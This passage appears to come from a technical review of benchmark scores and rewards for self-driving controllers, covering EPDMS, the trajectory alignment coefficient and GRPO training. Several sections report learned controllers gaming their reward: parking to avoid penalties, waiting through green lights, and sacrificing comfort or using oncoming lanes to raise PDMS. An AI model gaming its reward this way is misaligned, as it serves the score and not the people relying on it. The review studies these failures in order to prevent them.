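Penalties of this size could make a learning controller stop driving. A controller that completes only 10% of its trips averages −35 points even with the mild penalty of 50, so it does better by staying parked, where it learns nothing. With a penalty of 4 million points, driving would score better than parking only at a success rate above 99.997%. Sony AI ran into this problem when its heavily penalised racing program pulled over and waited for the other cars to pass.

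Knox and colleagues reply that there are other ways to keep a beginner controller moving. Training can start from a controller that already drives fairly well, or the penalty can start small and grow to its true value as the controller improves. They also point out that a mild penalty suits only one level of skill. A penalty of 10 points would keep the beginner driving but would be far too lenient for the same controller after a month of training.

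The reply is convincing in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test these remedies. The objection doesn't apply to a score that only ranks finished controllers, because nothing is learning from the score.

### Loopholes and warning signs

If trained controllers share a bad habit, the designer can check whether the score rewards it. The designer scores a run that contains the habit, then scores the same run changed only as much as needed to remove it. If the original run scores higher, the score probably has a loophole. For example, Inside's progress per second drops from 10.1 to 10 m/s when its path is moved back to the lane centre. The survey found only one subtle case, the rally cars that kept to the middle of the track because their reward favoured it.

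The scripted drivers have already shown that the simple score is missing attributes. Redundant attributes are harder to notice. For instance, a score that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts the damage to the car twice.

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error. A reward tuned this way may suit only the learning program and training time the team used, and it gives that program an unfair advantage in comparisons with others. Only one of the ten closely studied papers fully described its reward function, discount, ending rules and step length, so readers of the other nine would have had to write to the authors to run these checks.

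### Measuring agreement with an expert

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* extends the ordering check to many pairs of runs. An expert watches each pair and chooses the better run. The coefficient, or TAC, then measures how often the score agrees:

TAC = (A − D) / √((A + D + S) × (A + D + H))

A is the number of pairs on which the score and the expert agree, and D is the number on which they disagree. S is the number of pairs that tie only in the score, and H is the number that tie only in the expert's judgement. A TAC of 1 means complete agreement, and a TAC of −1 means complete disagreement.

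Suppose an expert ranks one run each by Steady, Inside, Parked and Hasty in that order, with Hasty last because its run ends in a crash. The four runs make six pairs.

| Score | Agree | Disagree | Tied in the score | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for finishing, −50 for a crash | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Collision-free or not | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.71 |
| Progress per second | 2 | 4 | 0 | −0.33 |

The simple score has a high TAC, even though one crash per kilometre is acceptable under it. Its TAC would be the same whether the crash penalty was 1 point or 4 million, because the order of the four runs wouldn't change. The indifference point therefore still needs to be calculated when the TAC is high.

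The researchers tested whether TAC helps people design rewards. The task was Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft, so the results are only indirect evidence about driving. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function to match the preferences of an expert, who had judged 148 pairs of landings. All could see the total reward of each run, and six also saw TAC after every change. The researchers then trained controllers with each person's final weights.

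| Measure | With TAC (6 people) | Without TAC (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Landings on the target pad | 63% | 20% |
| Average number of adjustments | 44 | 50 |

People who saw the TAC also reported about 30% less workload. The difference in landings is large but uncertain, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. The p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The same expert supplied all the preferences.

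The researchers then developed a smoother version of TAC that lets a program learn the weights from pairs of runs. In *Gran Turismo 7*, they labelled the faster run in each pair as better. Racing programs trained on the learned weights lapped the game's Le Mans circuit in 270.7 s on average, compared with 276.0 s for the default weights. When the labels favoured aggressive driving, the programs collided and left the track more often than with the default weights, but they did not finish in significantly higher positions. A reward can closely match the stated preferences without bringing the benefit people expected from them.

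### Human judgement and EPDMS

Scoring recorded human drivers is a quick check on a benchmark, because a good metric should rate most of their driving highly. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human drivers in NAVSIM's test scenes scored only 87 out of 100 for lane keeping, the same as for ego progress. A car fails the lane-keeping test if it is more than 0.5 m from the lane centre for over two seconds. Inside rightly fails it in any long bend, but a person who moves over to pass a stopped vehicle fails it too.

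Song and colleagues built a test from such cases, pairing the path that the human drove with an alternative that had clearly higher or lower progress. One member of the team chose the better path in each of 1,166 pairs, and EPDMS matched 41% of these choices, less than the 50% expected by chance. However, the team had looked for scenes in which EPDMS was likely to be wrong, so the figure is a poor guide to its performance in ordinary driving.

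The team also trained a vision-language model, a program that interprets both images and text, to make these choices. It agreed with the expert in 76% of pairs. But the expert had chosen the human's path in 78%, so always picking that path would have matched the expert slightly more often.

In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed unclear pairs from the same test, leaving 862. EPDMS matched 56.5% of these choices. Displacement error matched 70.5%, presumably because the human's path always has an error of zero. Their own system, in which a vision-language model decides which EPDMS rules apply to a scene, matched 82.8%, a clear improvement on always choosing the human's path.

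In a second test, annotators judged whether 1,083 clips of human driving were reasonable. EPDMS matched their judgements in 67% of cases when a score above 0.7 counted as reasonable, but in only 44% with a cut-off of 0.9. Labelling every clip reasonable would have matched them 77% of the time. This test also concentrated on clips in which the human driver had broken a rule or scored badly on one.

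These weaknesses may matter less when ranking planners. Sun and colleagues scored eight versions of published planners with both EPDMS and DriveJudge on NAVSIM's standard test scenes. The two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair, whose DriveJudge scores are 0.001 apart. Some of this agreement is expected, because DriveJudge uses the same rules. Still, EPDMS can misjudge unusual manoeuvres without much effect on the ranking, as long as they are rare.

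### Does a good score predict good driving?

An open-loop score should at least predict closed-loop driving, which is a harder test. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested this for steering error in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 neural networks to steer in CARLA, measured the average squared difference between each network's steering and an expert's, and then let the networks drive. In a town the networks had not seen, the correlation between steering error and successful trips was only 0.39 in magnitude.

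Two of the networks had similar steering errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every one, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. An average over thousands of images hides a brief mistake like that. Including images from cameras pointing to the left and right raised the correlation to 0.77, probably because these views resemble what a car sees after it has drifted off course. (Codevilla and colleagues left out the half of the networks with the largest errors, which tends to lower a correlation.)

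Closed-loop measures are also only partly correlated with each other. In the same study, the correlation between the average share of a trip completed and the distance between infractions was 0.44.

Newer open-loop scores track closed-loop scores more closely. Dauner and colleagues compared PDMS with 15-second closed-loop runs in nuPlan and found that it tracked the closed-loop score better than nuPlan's own open-loop measure did. Cao and colleagues later ran a larger comparison with 83 planners. The score from a single open-loop stage had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.89 for the two-stage test in NAVSIM's second version.

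The second stage helps because it tests recovery. It starts the car at artificial viewpoints around where the human driver ended up, and gives most weight to those nearest to where the tested car would have gone. The planner Latent TransFuser scored 62.3 on the recorded scenes and 61.0 on artificial copies of them, but 44.2 from the displaced viewpoints. Most of the drop therefore comes from the unfamiliar positions rather than the artificial images.

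A correlation of 0.89 is easier to reach when the planners vary widely. The 83 planners included ten very simple programs, such as ones that hold a constant speed, which any reasonable score would rank near the bottom. Cao and colleagues also had to leave out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort because nuPlan's closed-loop score doesn't support them, so the correlation doesn't show whether those parts of EPDMS predict anything.

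### Eight planners on two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues found eight planners with published results on both NAVSIM and the closed-loop Bench2Drive.

| Planner | PDMS | Collision score (NC) | Ego progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
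| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90 for PDMS, 0.83 for ego progress and 0.45 for the collision score. Wang and colleagues conclude that ego progress is the best single predictor of closed-loop success, but the data can't support the stronger claim that progress matters more than avoiding collisions.

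With only eight planners, the correlations are very uncertain. Their 95% ranges are roughly −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision score and 0.3 to 0.97 for ego progress, which overlap widely. A single planner also has a large effect. SafeDrive has the best collision score but ranks fifth in closed loop, and removing it raises the collision score's correlation from 0.45 to 0.67.

The collision scores also lie within 1.7 points of each other, whereas ego progress varies by 12.6 points. A measure on which the planners are nearly equal is a weak predictor of their order, however important it is. If Hasty were included, its collision score would be much lower than the rest and the correlation might be very different.

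Bench2Drive's driving score includes route completion, so some correlation with ego progress is almost guaranteed. A target that measured only injuries per kilometre could give the opposite result.

Wang and colleagues also tried simpler formulas. Multiplying the collision score, drivable area compliance and ego progress gave the same correlation as PDMS, 0.90. Multiplying only drivable area compliance and ego progress also gave 0.90, even though that formula ignores collisions, so this comparison evidently can't show whether a score treats collisions properly.

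PDMS seems useful for screening planners of this kind and is clearly better than displacement error, which had no reliable relationship with the closed-loop results. Choosing the safest of several good planners requires a test in which their collision rates differ measurably.

### Varying thresholds, routes and seeds

Every score contains settings that could reasonably have been different. A designer can check their effect by changing one at a time and seeing whether the controllers stay in the same order, as DrivingBench does with the width of its tolerance band. EPDMS's lane-keeping limit of 0.5 m is a good setting to test this way. At that limit Inside loses points relative to Steady, but at 1 m the two would tie if they did equally well on everything else.

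The choice of routes can matter even more. In one of Codevilla and colleagues' comparisons, a network trained without protection against overfitting completed 92% of its trips in the training town, and one trained with strong protection completed 88%. In the new town, the first completed 8% and the second 36%. Each test had 25 trips, so the networks differed by only one trip in the training town, but ranking them on that result would have favoured the network that did much worse in the new town.

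Resampling shows how much a ranking depends on the particular routes tested. A script draws 220 routes at random from Bench2Drive's 220, allowing repeats, then recalculates the ranking, and does this a thousand times. If one controller succeeds on 70% of routes and another on 66%, and their failures are unrelated, the first will lead in only about 82% of the draws.

Most published driving scores come from a single run, but a score can change with the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a simulation or training run. Wang and colleagues report that Bench2Drive's driving score varies by about 5 points between runs of the same model with different seeds. If that is the standard deviation, a 10-point difference between two controllers equals two standard errors after two runs of each. A 3-point difference would take 23 runs of each to reach the same margin.

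Cao and colleagues warn that switching the human-driver filter on or off, or installing a newer version of the numerical library NumPy, can affect NAVSIM scores. They therefore advise researchers to submit their planners to the official leaderboard, where the same software scores every entry.

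## What controllers learn when trained on a score

Reinforcement learning tests a score far more widely than a few scripted drivers can. In one of the experiments below, a single training stage scored about 3.7 million candidate paths, any of which could have exposed a flaw in the score that nobody had thought of.

### From a score to a reward

Most of the recent controllers in this section learned in two stages. They first imitated recorded human drivers and then trained on a benchmark score, usually with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each scene, GRPO works as follows:

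1. The controller proposes a group of paths, often eight.
2. The benchmark's software gives each path a score, such as its PDMS.
3. The training program converts each score into an advantage, which shows how much better or worse the path is than the rest of its group.
4. The program adjusts the network so that paths with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

The advantage is

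advantage = (score of the path − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The table works this out for two invented scenes with four paths each.

| Scene | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One path leaves the road | 0.90, 0.90, 0.95, 0 | +0.53, +0.53, +0.66, −1.73 |
| All paths are safe | 0.90, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |

In the scene with a failure, the controller mainly learns to stay on the road. In the safe scene, a score difference of 0.05 produces a strong push towards the higher-scoring paths, because the formula divides by a very small standard deviation. Under PDMS, a 12-point difference in ego progress is enough to cause this. Controllers trained by imitation already avoid collisions and stay on the road in well over 90% of NAVSIM scenes, so progress is probably the main thing that varies in many groups.

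A measure that isn't part of the score doesn't affect the advantage, so training can make that measure much worse without lowering the reward.

### Training on PDMS

*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on controllers built on vision-language models, all evaluated with the same software. One was ReCogDrive, which plans from a single front-camera image. In three comparisons of an imitation-trained version with one trained further on PDMS, the extra training raised PDMS by 4.1 to 4.8 points. Staying on the road accounted for 2.2 to 2.7 points of the gain and ego progress for about 1.7. Time-to-collision added less than half a point, and at-fault collisions hardly changed.

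More than half of the gain came from scenes in which a score of zero became positive. A very small change in the path can do this. Fu and colleagues had their own controller plan each of NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes six times. In 143 scenes the best and worst plans were never more than 1 m apart, yet their scores differed by at least 50 points out of 100. In one scene the plans were within half a metre of each other, but two scored about 87 and four scored zero for leaving the road. Moving a path back inside the road edge improves the driving if the map is accurate, but the improvement is small for such a large jump in score.

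Fu and colleagues then scored the same controllers with EPDMS, which also covers lane keeping and extended comfort, the consistency of successive plans.

| Controller | PDMS | EPDMS | Extended comfort | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 86.4 → 90.7 | 86.4 → 81.3 | 86.2 → 27.5 | 97.1 → 90.9 |
| Qwen-Drive | 88.0 → 90.5 | 85.8 → 82.0 | 63.7 → 19.7 | 97.5 → 96.0 |
| NoRD | 76.6 → 85.8 | 76.3 → 84.5 | 81.9 → 80.0 | 93.3 → 93.2 |

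A larger version of ReCogDrive behaved like the smaller one. Its extended comfort fell from 85.4 to 21.5, and its EPDMS fell by 6.1 points. PDMS scores each plan separately, so a controller loses no points if its next plan contradicts the last one. When Fu and colleagues averaged four plans per scene for their own PDMS-trained controller, extended comfort rose by only half a point, so random variation in the controller's output doesn't fully explain the inconsistency.

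Extended comfort has a weight of 2/16 in EPDMS, so the smaller ReCogDrive's 59-point loss on that measure lowers its total by roughly 7 points. Worse lane keeping lowers it by almost another point. EPDMS fell by only 5.1, so the other measures must have added about 3 points. Whether the trained version drives worse overall depends on how much one values smooth, consistent plans, but a passenger would be unlikely to accept such a large drop in extended comfort. On NAVSIM's set of difficult scenes, the change in EPDMS was too small to distinguish from chance.

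The side effects also change the ranking. OneVL, which was trained without reinforcement learning, scores 1.8 points below the reinforcement-trained ReCogDrive on PDMS but 7.6 points above it on EPDMS.

NoRD is the exception. Training on PDMS raised its EPDMS by 8.2 points and lowered its extended comfort by only 1.9 points. It started about ten points below the others, so it had more to gain from basic improvements. Before the training, it also relied much less on its camera than other controllers. Replacing every image with plain grey lowered its PDMS by 18.6 points, compared with 43 to 50 for two others. This helps explain the large gain, but not why NoRD's plans stayed consistent.

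Training on the score can also undo an earlier safety improvement. Fu and colleagues taught one controller to cope with blurred and dark images during imitation, which reduced its average drop in PDMS on such images to 0.4 points. After reinforcement learning on clear images, the drop grew to 0.8 points. On blurred images the controller lost points for time-to-collision and collisions but regained some for progress, because it kept moving ahead when it could see less.

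### Imitation against reinforcement

*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two published versions of the smaller ReCogDrive on 12,118 NAVSIM scenes. Fu and colleagues tested the same controller, so these results are not independent confirmation of theirs. Scores here run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Imitation | Reinforced | Scenes in which only the imitation version lost marks | Scenes in which only the reinforced version lost marks |
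|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 0.980 | 0.981 | 101 | 88 |
| Drivable area compliance | 0.946 | 0.976 | 440 | 72 |
| Time-to-collision | 0.941 | 0.951 | 337 | 216 |
| Ego progress | 0.804 | 0.858 | – | – |
| PDMS | 0.861 | 0.904 | – | – |
| Driving direction compliance (not in PDMS) | 0.981 | 0.967 | 31 | 221 |

The gain of 0.043 in PDMS is well established, with a 95% range of 0.039 to 0.048. But the reinforced version drove against the direction of its lane more often. This may be because a car can improve its drivable area score by moving away from the road edge and into the oncoming lane. The averages can't confirm this, because they don't show whether the two changes occurred in the same scenes.

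Huang and colleagues also ran both versions on a full-size electric van. The main route was 144 m long with a left-hand bend of about 55 degrees, and the speed limit was 4 m/s. The team drove the versions in pairs, in random order, and the safety driver didn't know which version was running. The score for each drive was the share of the route the van covered before the safety driver had to intervene.

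Neither version completed the route in any of its six drives. The imitation version averaged 41.2 m and the reinforced version 51.6 m. The reinforced version went further in all six pairs, by between 2 m and 27 m. If the versions were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 64. On a straight route, both versions completed all three drives. In a single pair on a right-hand bend, the reinforced version again went further, 98 m against 83 m.

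The drives suggest that part of the simulated improvement carries over to a real vehicle, but they give little evidence of how large that part is. Huang and colleagues' statistical test for the average gain was inconclusive after six pairs. Both versions planned paths towards the inner kerb of the bend, and neither had been trained on images from the van's camera, so the comparison is between two controllers failing in the same way. Distance before an intervention is also a progress measure. At low speed on a route without obstacles, it would hardly reveal whether a controller tends to use the oncoming lane or change plans abruptly.

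### Progress first or safety first

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, trained a planner called AutoDrive-P³ with two rewards. Their progress-heavy reward was PDMS, which they describe as dominated by ego progress because that term has a large weight and is relatively easy to improve. Their safety reward was zero if the path failed the collision or drivable-area check, and otherwise the sum of those two scores and a bonus for ending near the human driver's final position.

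| Reward | Collision score | Drivable area | Time-to-collision | Ego progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress-heavy only | 94.8 | 95.1 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Safety only | 99.1 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| Both at once | 98.0 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Safety, then progress | 98.9 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| Progress, then safety | 98.6 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 88.9 | 91.8 |

Before any reinforcement learning, the planner scored 81.7 on ego progress and 87.8 on PDMS. Training on the progress-heavy reward made it drive aggressively, and it lost almost six times as many points for collisions as it did with the safety reward. With the safety reward it drove carefully, but its progress stayed at its starting level, six points below that of the recorded human drivers. Three rounds of training on the progress-heavy reward followed by two on the safety reward gave the best total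 score. Ye and colleagues explain that the planner first learns faster ways of driving, and the safety reward then removes the dangerous ones.

The progress-heavy reward produced an odd result, because training on PDMS lowered PDMS by 2.1 points, whereas in Fu and colleagues' tests it raised PDMS every time. This is a failure of the training process and not an example of Goodhart's law, since a planner that exploited a flaw in PDMS would have a high PDMS. Ye and colleagues observed that progress improved quickly and safety began to recover only afterwards, so three rounds may have been too few. Their experiment is better evidence that progress is the easiest part of PDMS to learn than that PDMS necessarily produces reckless driving.

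Which version is best also depends on how PDMS weighs collisions against progress. The winning schedule loses 1.4 points for collisions, compared with 0.9 for the safety-only planner, but its extra 7.4 points of ego progress more than make up for this by adding about 3 points to PDMS. When Ye and colleagues added time-to-collision to the safety reward, collisions fell slightly and time-to-collision improved, but progress dropped by 2 points and PDMS by 0.6. They rejected this version as too conservative, though a designer who cared more about collisions might have kept it.

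The same schedule improved ReCogDrive's PDMS from 90.6 to 91.0 and its EPDMS from 82.7 to 83.7. Its extended comfort rose only from 26.8 to 29.8, so changing the order of the rewards didn't repair the damage to a measure that neither reward included.

### Paying for progress only when the plan is safe

Another approach is to give extra credit for progress only if the path passes every safety check. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, used this reward to train the part of their planner that corrects the positions along a path:

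reward = PDMS + λ × EP × (2 − EP)

The second term is zero unless the path gets full marks for at-fault collisions, drivable area, time-to-collision and comfort. EP is ego progress from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus grows more slowly as progress increases. Raising EP from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.09, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.01.

The bonus changes how much risk is worth taking to make more progress. Under PDMS alone, raising ego progress from 0.8 to 1 on an otherwise perfect path improves the expected score if it adds less than an 8.3% risk of scoring zero. With λ = 1, the limit falls to 6.2%, because a failure also forfeits the bonus. For a slow path with an ego progress of 0.4, the bonus raises the limit from 25% to 31%. It therefore gives controllers more incentive to speed up on slow paths and slightly less on fast ones.

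In practice it made little difference. Ma, Chen and colleagues continued training from the same starting point with four values of λ.

| λ | PDMS |
|---|---|
| 0 (PDMS alone) | 88.738 |
| 0.5 | 88.749 |
| 1 | 88.840 |
| 2 | 88.720 |

The best value gained 0.10 points. Fu and colleagues found that the PDMS of a single finished controller can vary by 0.06 to 0.18 points just from random choices during evaluation. CARE-Drive avoids that variation by always choosing its most likely path, but its training still involves random choices, and each row seems to come from one training run, so the gain could easily be due to chance. PDMS already has gates for collisions and drivable area, so another gate would add little.

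Larger safety penalties didn't help either. Ma, Chen and colleagues deducted extra points for collisions and for leaving the road, in one test while training the positions along the path and in another while training the car's heading. Neither version had a better PDMS or a lower overall rate of violations. With the heading penalty, the number of scenes with a collision deduction fell from 204 to 201, but the number in which the car left the road rose from 497 to 522. A larger penalty makes a failure count for more in training, but it doesn't necessarily help the planner find the small change of path that would prevent it.

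### One reward or many

All these rewards start from a benchmark score. Researchers who train controllers from scratch in a simulator can choose rewards more freely, and they disagree about how to design them. A common design adds up many hand-made terms, such as rewards for the right speed, position and heading. Another rewards the result and lets the controller learn how to achieve it.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, argue for rewarding route completion alone. Their reward for each time step is

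reward = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (soft penalty factors) − T

Minor violations, such as speeding, reduce the factors below 1, so the car earns less for the distance it covers. Major violations, such as a collision or running a red light, end the run. T is 1 for those two and 0 otherwise. A complete route is worth 100 points, so a car that crashes loses points mainly because it can't drive the rest of the route.

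Jaeger and colleagues mainly compare CaRL with Roach, a widely used controller whose reward has many terms. Under Roach's reward, a car earns the speed reward in full for standing still at a red light, whereas CaRL's reward gives nothing for waiting. Lights in CARLA are red for much longer than they are green, and some of the controllers they trained on Roach's reward learned to wait through the green phase and collect the reward for the next red one. Many later stopped doing this, but still slowed down as they approached a green light.

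The batch size, which is the number of simulator steps averaged over for each adjustment of the network, also affects training differently under the two rewards. The table gives the mean CARLA driving scores over five training runs.

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many terms | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, route completion | 21 | 38 |

With small batches, the detailed guidance of the many-term reward works better, but when batches were large, that reward led to cars that didn't drive at all on many routes, because a stationary car already scores well on position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps makes it harder for the controller to escape this partial solution.

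Large batches matter because they let many computers share the training. CaRL trained for 300 million steps instead of Roach's usual 10 million and reached a driving score of 64. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, and Think2Drive, another reinforcement-learning planner, scored 7 in Jaeger and colleagues' reproduction. CaRL also hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach did.

Most of this 42-point lead came from better training settings and far more training, rather than directly from the reward. Better settings alone raised Roach from 22 to 34, and CaRL's reward added only 4 points to that at its best batch size. The remaining 26 points came mainly from the extra training. The simple reward made that scale possible, but Jaeger and colleagues report no Roach run of the same length. PlanT 2.0, which is trained by imitation, has since overtaken CaRL on these routes with a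 score of 74.7.

On nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 with recorded traffic and 90.6 with traffic that reacts to the car, the best results among the purely learned planners that Jaeger and colleagues compared. A nuPlan run lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route earlier, so they had to add a small reward for every moment without a major violation, and a parked car would also collect that reward.

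A reward with many terms can also work at scale. GIGAFLOW, which Jaeger and colleagues discuss, varies the weights of its reward terms during training and gives them to the controller as an input, so the designer can choose a driving style afterwards. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, against 93.1 for the best version of CaRL. GIGAFLOW needed about a thousand times as many steps, but its simulator is so fast that total compute was similar. This weakens the argument that trade-offs between terms prevent large-scale training.

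Under CaRL's reward, Steady and Inside both earn 100 points, unless one of the soft penalties covers lane position. Parked earns nothing. Hasty earns 100 in 60 runs and 49 in the other 40, an average of 79.6 before any deduction for speeding. A crash halfway therefore scores 49 points more than staying parked, so the reward fails Knox and colleagues' ordering check. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small on purpose, so that a controller early in training isn't punished for starting to drive. The number of points lost in a crash also shrinks along the route, from about 101 at the start to 6 with 5% of the route left.

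Leaving progress out of the reward entirely is worse. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier reward that penalises only collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward is never to move. The controller trained on it learned to drive only because it also imitated human drivers and because recorded traffic runs into a stationary car.

Some evidence from racing supports more detailed rewards. Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021) compared rewards based on position, speed and steering for simulated scale-model cars in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*. The fastest laps came from a reward that compared the car's position and speed with a precalculated line of minimum curvature. Such a line guides the controller at every step, which matters when training is short. But a controller loses reward if it finds a better line, and later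 racing programs with much more training did well with rewards for progress and penalties for leaving the track.

When computing power for training is limited, hand-designed reward terms are a reasonable choice, provided someone checks the controller for habits like waiting at green lights. With enough computing power, rewarding the result gives such habits fewer ways to develop.

### Measures kept out of training

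For any training reward, the tester needs some measures that the reward does not include. The simplest method is to choose them before training, record their values for the starting controller and compare them afterwards. For a controller that trains on PDMS, they should include driving direction, extended comfort, lane keeping and clearance from the lane markings. It also helps to decide in advance how large a drop in these measures is acceptable, because people may be tempted to excuse a larger one if the main score rises by 4 points.

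In the running example, suppose Steady trains on progress per second with a penalty for collisions and gradually comes to drive like Inside. Its reward rises by 1%, and it still has no collisions. But its smallest clearance falls from 0.85 m to 0.05 m, so a tester who monitors clearance would notice the change long before the first crash.

Some scenes should stay out of training as well. In a study by Huang and colleagues, a planner repeatedly proposed 20 paths per scene, a learned critic picked one, and the planner trained on the picks. The training recordings came from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and the team kept Boston for testing. On the scenes that the loop used for its own evaluation, the new versions averaged 0.053 higher in PDMS than the published planner they started from, but in Boston they averaged 0.089 lower. About 70% of that difference already appeared on new recordings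 from the three training cities, so an unfamiliar city was only part of the problem.

The critic's errors weren't the cause either. A statistical test using the true PDMS on the loop's own evaluation scenes would still have accepted 8 of these 15 versions, all of which were worse in Boston. The same test accepted none of them when it used the true PDMS on the new recordings from the training cities.

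Huang and colleagues argue that the separate test should decide whether to keep a new version, since a team that only reports the result may still keep a worse controller. Their procedure runs the old and new versions on the same held-out recordings and updates a confidence interval for the average difference after each one. It keeps the new version only if the whole interval is above zero, and returns to the old one if the recordings run out first. The interval remains valid no matter how often the tester checks it. Among 76 pairs of planners with a known difference, the procedure accepted 11 of the 12 real improvements and none of the 59 that were worse.

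This caution can also limit improvement. In another experiment, the planner learned from new human recordings and its gains did carry over to Boston. Its PDMS there rose from 0.638 to 0.674 when the separate test decided which versions to accept. It rose to 0.689 when true scores from the loop's own scenes decided instead, because that rule also kept small improvements that the separate test couldn't confirm.

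A planner needs to be tested both on new scenes and with new measures. The Boston test also used PDMS, so a planner that had learned to use the oncoming lane could have passed it. Applying a new measure only to familiar scenes won't show whether an improvement carries over to new ones.

When a held-out measure reveals a problem, designers will naturally want to add that measure to the reward. Fu and colleagues suggest doing this with extended comfort. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) had already done so in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*. Their planner chooses among 16,384 fixed paths and trains on each path's EPDMS, with a further deduction of 0.2 if a plan differs too sharply from the one before. They also tested the planner in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator not used for training, and take its strong results there as evidence that it doesn't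 merely exploit its reward. The scenes and the feedback were new, but HUGSIM's score is again based largely on collisions, drivable area, time-to-collision and comfort.

Once a measure is part of the reward, a good value is no longer independent evidence of good driving, so the tester needs another measure. For a planner like this one, sensible choices would be clearance from lane markings and cyclists, and collisions per kilometre on long closed-loop routes.
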